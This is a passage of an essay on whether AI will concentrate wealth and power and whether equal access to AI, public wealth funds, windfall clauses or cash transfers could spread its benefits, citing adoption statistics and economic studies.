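Laine says he was more worried about humanity's position as a whole than about the gap between rich and poor, which many readers took to be his essay's main subject. He thinks AI that replaces labour would give society less reason to care about people and would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. He and Luke Drago develop the idea in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that includes a modified version of his own. The title refers to the "resource curse" of some oil-rich countries, whose rulers can live off oil and so have little reason to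 educate people or listen to taxpayers. Since the industrial revolution, most governments have needed healthy, educated people to work and pay taxes. Income from AI could replace those taxes, as oil income does in countries with the resource curse.

The same could happen to workers' power over employers. A strike works because the employer loses money while the workers stay at home. If AI can do their jobs, the employer loses little or nothing. Trammell and Patel describe a related theory that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. On that theory, people who lost their economic power would eventually lose their political power too.

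They are more optimistic themselves. They think people can get power from being able to destroy things as well as from doing work that others need, and that new technology may spread this destructive ability widely. They compare work to exercise. When the physical jobs that used to keep people fit disappeared, people went to the gym instead of bringing the jobs back. Similarly, they think societies could find a deliberate way to keep power widely shared. But the ability to do damage is a dangerous basis for democracy, because a threat strong enough to impress a government could also kill a lot of people.

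Pensioners are a more reassuring example. They no longer work, but governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because they vote. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a generous democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. Established democracies would also have strong institutions in place when AI arrives. Both examples are limited, though, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and so do pensioners' children.

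Owning the machines might not protect people either. According to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, humans could live off the profits of an economy run by AI, but this is unlikely to happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people own all the capital at the start. An owner who can't understand the accounts has to trust the AI that prepares them. The value of shares also depends on courts enforcing the owner's rights, and Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a government with a robotic army could suppress a revolt without any popular support.

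Competition between countries could make this worse. A government that spends little on its citizens can invest more in machines, and over fifty years the gap between it and more generous countries could become as large as the one between the two families. In the Forethought interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies. Today, a government that neglects its people's health and schooling has less productive workers, which limits how fast its economy can grow, but full automation would remove that limit.

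## Would equal access to AI spread the benefits?

A government that wanted everyone to gain from AI could give everyone access to the AI or share out the money it earns. Sharing access costs far less. It should work well if what people lack is intelligence, because an AI can supply that. It should work less well if they lack capital, customers or reliable electricity.

### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates AI use in each country from anonymised data on its own products, adjusted for internet access and the devices people own. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) defines a user as anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. By that measure, 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 28.8 percent in the Global North,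 roughly the rich countries, and 16.2 percent in the South. It was above 70 percent in the United Arab Emirates but only 33 percent in the United States, which ranked 21st although it is home to most of the leading AI companies.

AI use also differs within countries. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 percent of upper-income American adults use chatbots, compared with 41 percent of lower-income adults. At work, education matters at least as much. Among workers with a bachelor's degree, 46 percent had used AI to summarise, translate or interpret information, compared with 16 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school (U.S. Census Bureau, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). Among businesses in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, large firms are more than twice as likely as the average firm to use AI (Gibson,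 *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*, 2026).

Whether these gaps are widening depends on how one measures them, though news stories usually say they are. The table compares Microsoft's figures with the share of American cardholders who pay for an AI service, as reported in Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*.

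| | Richer group | Poorer group | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North and South, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.8 |
| North and South, second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.8 |
| Highest and lowest US incomes, first quarter of 2025 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.4 points | 2.3 |
| Highest and lowest US incomes, first quarter of 2026 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 2.6 points | 2.1 |

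Both differences grew, but neither ratio did. When a technology is new, the difference in percentage points nearly always grows for a while, even if use is rising by the same proportion in both groups. It shrinks later, when the richer group runs out of people who haven't tried the technology.

Use of Claude looks less evenly spread. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* says the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45 percent in the previous report. Anthropic's *Economic Research* found that a country with 1 percent more income per person used Claude about 0.7 percent more. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much. Strauss (2026) replies in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* that the relationship disappears among middle-income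 countries, where much of the world's population lives. Claude is also unusual in how wealthy its American users are. The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier* describes a survey in which 80 percent of them lived in households with incomes above $100,000, compared with 37 percent of Meta AI's users.

### Getting connected and paying for the best model

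Someone without internet access can't use a chatbot. In *The 12-Point Gap*, scenarica quotes International Telecommunication Union figures that put internet access at 94 percent in high-income countries and 23 percent in low-income ones. scenarica then argues that the remaining barriers to AI are not physical, but these figures seem to contradict that. Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) also lists lack of electricity and basic digital skills as barriers, and adds that models have historically worked better in English. AI companies can fix the language problem themselves. Microsoft credits better Japanese-language AI with helping to raise use in Japan.

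Basic use is free for people who are online, but the best versions cost money. In 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT free, for $20 a month or for $200 a month, with higher limits and stronger models for people who paid more. The top plan cost $2,400 a year, about twice the World Bank's upper limit on average income for a low-income country. Some people get a better model through their job. Among Americans who used AI for work, Ipsos (2026) found that 33 percent used a service from their employer, 50 percent used their own subscription or none, and 11 percent used both.

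Open-weight models are the main alternative to paying for access. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably fairer, since a developer can train a model on public questions, even by accident.

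Even a ten-month wait for a free copy of the world's best technology is short, but running the copy costs money. Tunguz (2026) notes that Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people would therefore have to rent access from a company that owns the chips. Tunguz found that the typical leading open model was only about 15 percent cheaper to rent than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest was about 90 percent cheaper. Smaller models do more to widen access. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before.

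### Being allowed to use it

Money doesn't always buy access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Epoch AI's data lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased and has no score for it, so the four-month lag doesn't account for it. The public is therefore further behind the leading companies than comparisons of released models suggest. Access also depends on where people live, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China.

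Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Epoch AI researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open model, security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) also notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't recall the copies.

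Restricting access to a model also gives the chosen organisations an advantage. A large bank with early access can repair its software months before a small bank without it. A developer could reduce this unfairness by choosing recipients based on how many people depend on them rather than how much they spend, and by sharing the repairs widely, though it would still decide who gets access.

### Having something to use it on

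About half of American adults don't use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, while less than a third gave not knowing how to use them as one. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start using one within a year. The survey didn't offer cost as a reason, but cost can't explain why people avoid a free product. Some of the uninterested may have little use for a chatbot. A roofer has fewer reports to summarise than an accountant, and such differences between jobs may explain much of the difference by education in the Census Bureau's figures.

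The poorest countries face the same problem on a larger scale. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak management, data and institutions among the barriers to turning access into productivity. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks in local languages, rather than trying to build leading models. A tool that identifies a crop disease from a photograph could help many farmers, provided they can buy the treatment.

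People may also need practice to benefit from AI. The Decoder reports that experienced Claude users succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newcomers at similar tasks. Practice may account for only part of that difference, because Anthropic had Claude judge success and people who got poor results had probably stopped using it.

### What free computers achieved

Governments and charities have given computers to poor children to try to close an earlier gap in access to technology, and economists have studied the results.

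- In California, Fairlie and Robinson (2013), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement among Schoolchildren*, studied 1,123 pupils who had no computer at home. A random half got one free. They used it a lot, but their grades, test scores and attendance did not change.
- Romania gave poor families vouchers worth about €200 towards a computer. Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2011), in *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital*, compared families just below the income limit with families just above it. Children in the families that qualified became better with computers but got lower school grades.
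- Peru gave laptops to pupils in rural primary schools chosen at random. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, followed 531 schools for ten years and found no gain in academic performance or university enrolment.

These results count against the expectation that access alone will make children's prospects more equal. But an AI tutor can find out what a pupil has misunderstood, which a laptop in 2010 didn't do. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) tested something closer to this in *Disrupting Education?*, using a lottery to offer free places at after-school centres in Delhi where software adjusted the lessons to each pupil's level. After four and a half months, the winners were 0.37 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi, which are large effects for so short a time. The children also had set hours and an instructor, so the gains can't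 all be credited to the software. A chatbot on a child's phone provides neither set hours nor an instructor.

Access alone has sometimes helped adults who already had work to do. When mobile phones reached the coast of Kerala in India between 1997 and 2001, fishermen could call several markets before deciding where to land their catch. Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, found that their profits rose by 8 percent on average while customers paid 4 percent less, mainly because fish no longer rotted in markets with too few buyers. The fishermen already had boats, skill and fish, and the phones gave them the information they lacked. Cheap AI should help most when people are in the same position, such as a competent mechanic who can't read the language of the manual.

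### Sharing the AI itself

Apart from open models, the most modest proposal is public computing. In 2023, a US government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would give academics and small companies computing power and data, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. This is a sensible way to help researchers who have good ideas but lack the chips to pursue them. But large technology companies spend many times that amount on data centres every year, so a public facility of this size would not give its users as much computing power as those companies have. The government would also have to keep replacing obsolete chips.

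Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested "universal basic compute" on the All-In podcast in 2024. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model and could use it, sell it or donate it. At 2025 prices, a $20 monthly subscription for 8 billion people would cost about $1.9 trillion a year, though the company would spend less than that to provide it.

The right to sell is the important part of Altman's idea because it turns the allowance into a cash payment. A village shopkeeper with no use for a supercomputer could sell her slice to a drug company. A fixed amount of computing loses value as chips get cheaper, so it would be a poor replacement for a wage. A fixed share of all computing would do better, because the total keeps growing. But giving people a share of the world's computers means giving them part ownership, and the present owners would presumably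 want payment.

### Sharing ownership and income

Proposals to share the money differ in who pays and who receives it. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a national scheme. Each year, large American companies would give an American Equity Fund new shares worth 2.5 percent of their value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. Every adult citizen would receive an equal part. If nobody sold any shares, citizens would own about 22 percent of the companies through the fund after ten years. Altman estimated that each adult would then get about $13,500 a year, assuming that companies and land had doubled in value. That assumption is optimistic because the tax would lower their value by reducing what investors earn. An investor who expects a 5 percent annual return would lose half of it to the tax.

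A public wealth fund can also buy its shares on the market. Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project, an American think tank, proposed a version in *Social Wealth Fund for America* (2018). The government would build a large portfolio and pay everyone the same dividend. If a larger share of national income went to owners, the dividend would rise automatically. A fund worth $7 trillion that paid out 4 percent a year would give each American adult about $1,050. The main difficulty is raising the $7 trillion, preferably before AI raises share prices.

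Alaska has run a fund like this on oil money since 1976 and has paid residents a dividend since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the dividend by more than half to help balance the budget, and the state has usually paid less than the original formula provides since. Citizens who own shares only through a government depend on that government to keep paying them.

Governments can tax capital without setting up a fund. Gabriel Zucman, a French economist, proposed in a 2024 report for the G20 that billionaires pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. He estimated that this would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people. Rich people can move themselves or their companies, so enough countries would have to cooperate to make moving pointless. The tax would slow the growth of large fortunes but not stop it. The family that turned $1 million into $74 million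 over fifty years would still have about $29 million if it paid 2 percent of its wealth each year.

Most of these schemes would benefit people in one country. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to reach everybody else, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Signing costs a company little today, because it will probably never earn that much. In one illustrative schedule, a firm pays nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of the world's annual output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of it, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

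If the world produced $100 trillion a year, a firm with profits of $500 billion would owe $4 billion, or 50 cents for each person on earth. A firm with profits of $2 trillion would owe $209 billion.

| Scheme | Who would share it equally | Each person's yearly amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall clause, one firm earning $2 trillion | Everyone in the world | About $26 |
| Zucman's tax on billionaires | Everyone in the world | $25 to $31 |
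| Alaska's dividend in 2025 | Alaskan residents | $1,000 |
| American Equity Fund after ten years | American adults | $13,500 |

Neither the windfall clause nor Zucman's proposal requires equal payments to everyone, and $200 billion would do far more good if it went only to the poorest. But the table shows roughly how much AI would have to earn before sharing the money globally could replace anyone's wage.

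A company may also come to regret a promise to share future profits. When OpenAI created a profit-making company in 2019, it capped the return for its first investors at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, when investors wanted ordinary shares. A contract with outside beneficiaries would be harder to escape, but a firm that earned 2 percent of the world's output could afford to fight it in court for years. The clause also wouldn't cover profits that went to a chipmaker or landowner who had never signed it.

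The simplest way to share the money, whatever its source, is to send people cash. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked a little over an hour less per week, and their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. That lost work matters in today's economy, but it would matter much less if machines did most of the work.

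The same payment to every American adult would cost more than $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of what the country produces. Landlords and shops might also raise their prices. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) found that local prices in rural Kenya rose by only about 0.1 percent when a charity gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 poor households. But Kenyan shops had plenty of spare capacity, which a crowded city's housing market lacks.

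In an economy that no longer needed people's work, cash payments would be meant to let people buy food, housing and whatever else they wanted, and money does that reliably. Studies found that the children of Swedish and Georgian lottery winners did no better than other children, but those studies tested whether money makes the next generation more successful, which would not be the purpose of the payments.

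### If AI simply gets cheaper

Redistribution may be unnecessary if competition makes AI nearly free. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. At that rate, a service that costs $200 a month today would cost $2 in two years, less than many people in poor countries already spend on their phones. Past innovations offer some support for this view. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

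Falling prices are the strongest reason to think that the cost of today's AI is a temporary barrier. A mother who wants advice about her child's fever only needs an AI that is good enough, even if somebody else has a better one. But in a negotiation or on a stock market, it matters a great deal whether competitors have better AI. When last year's model becomes free, the richest traders will be using this year's, which they may have been allowed to buy before anyone else.

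Lower prices also do little for people without an income. Most of the consumers in Nordhaus's figures earned a wage or lived with someone who did.
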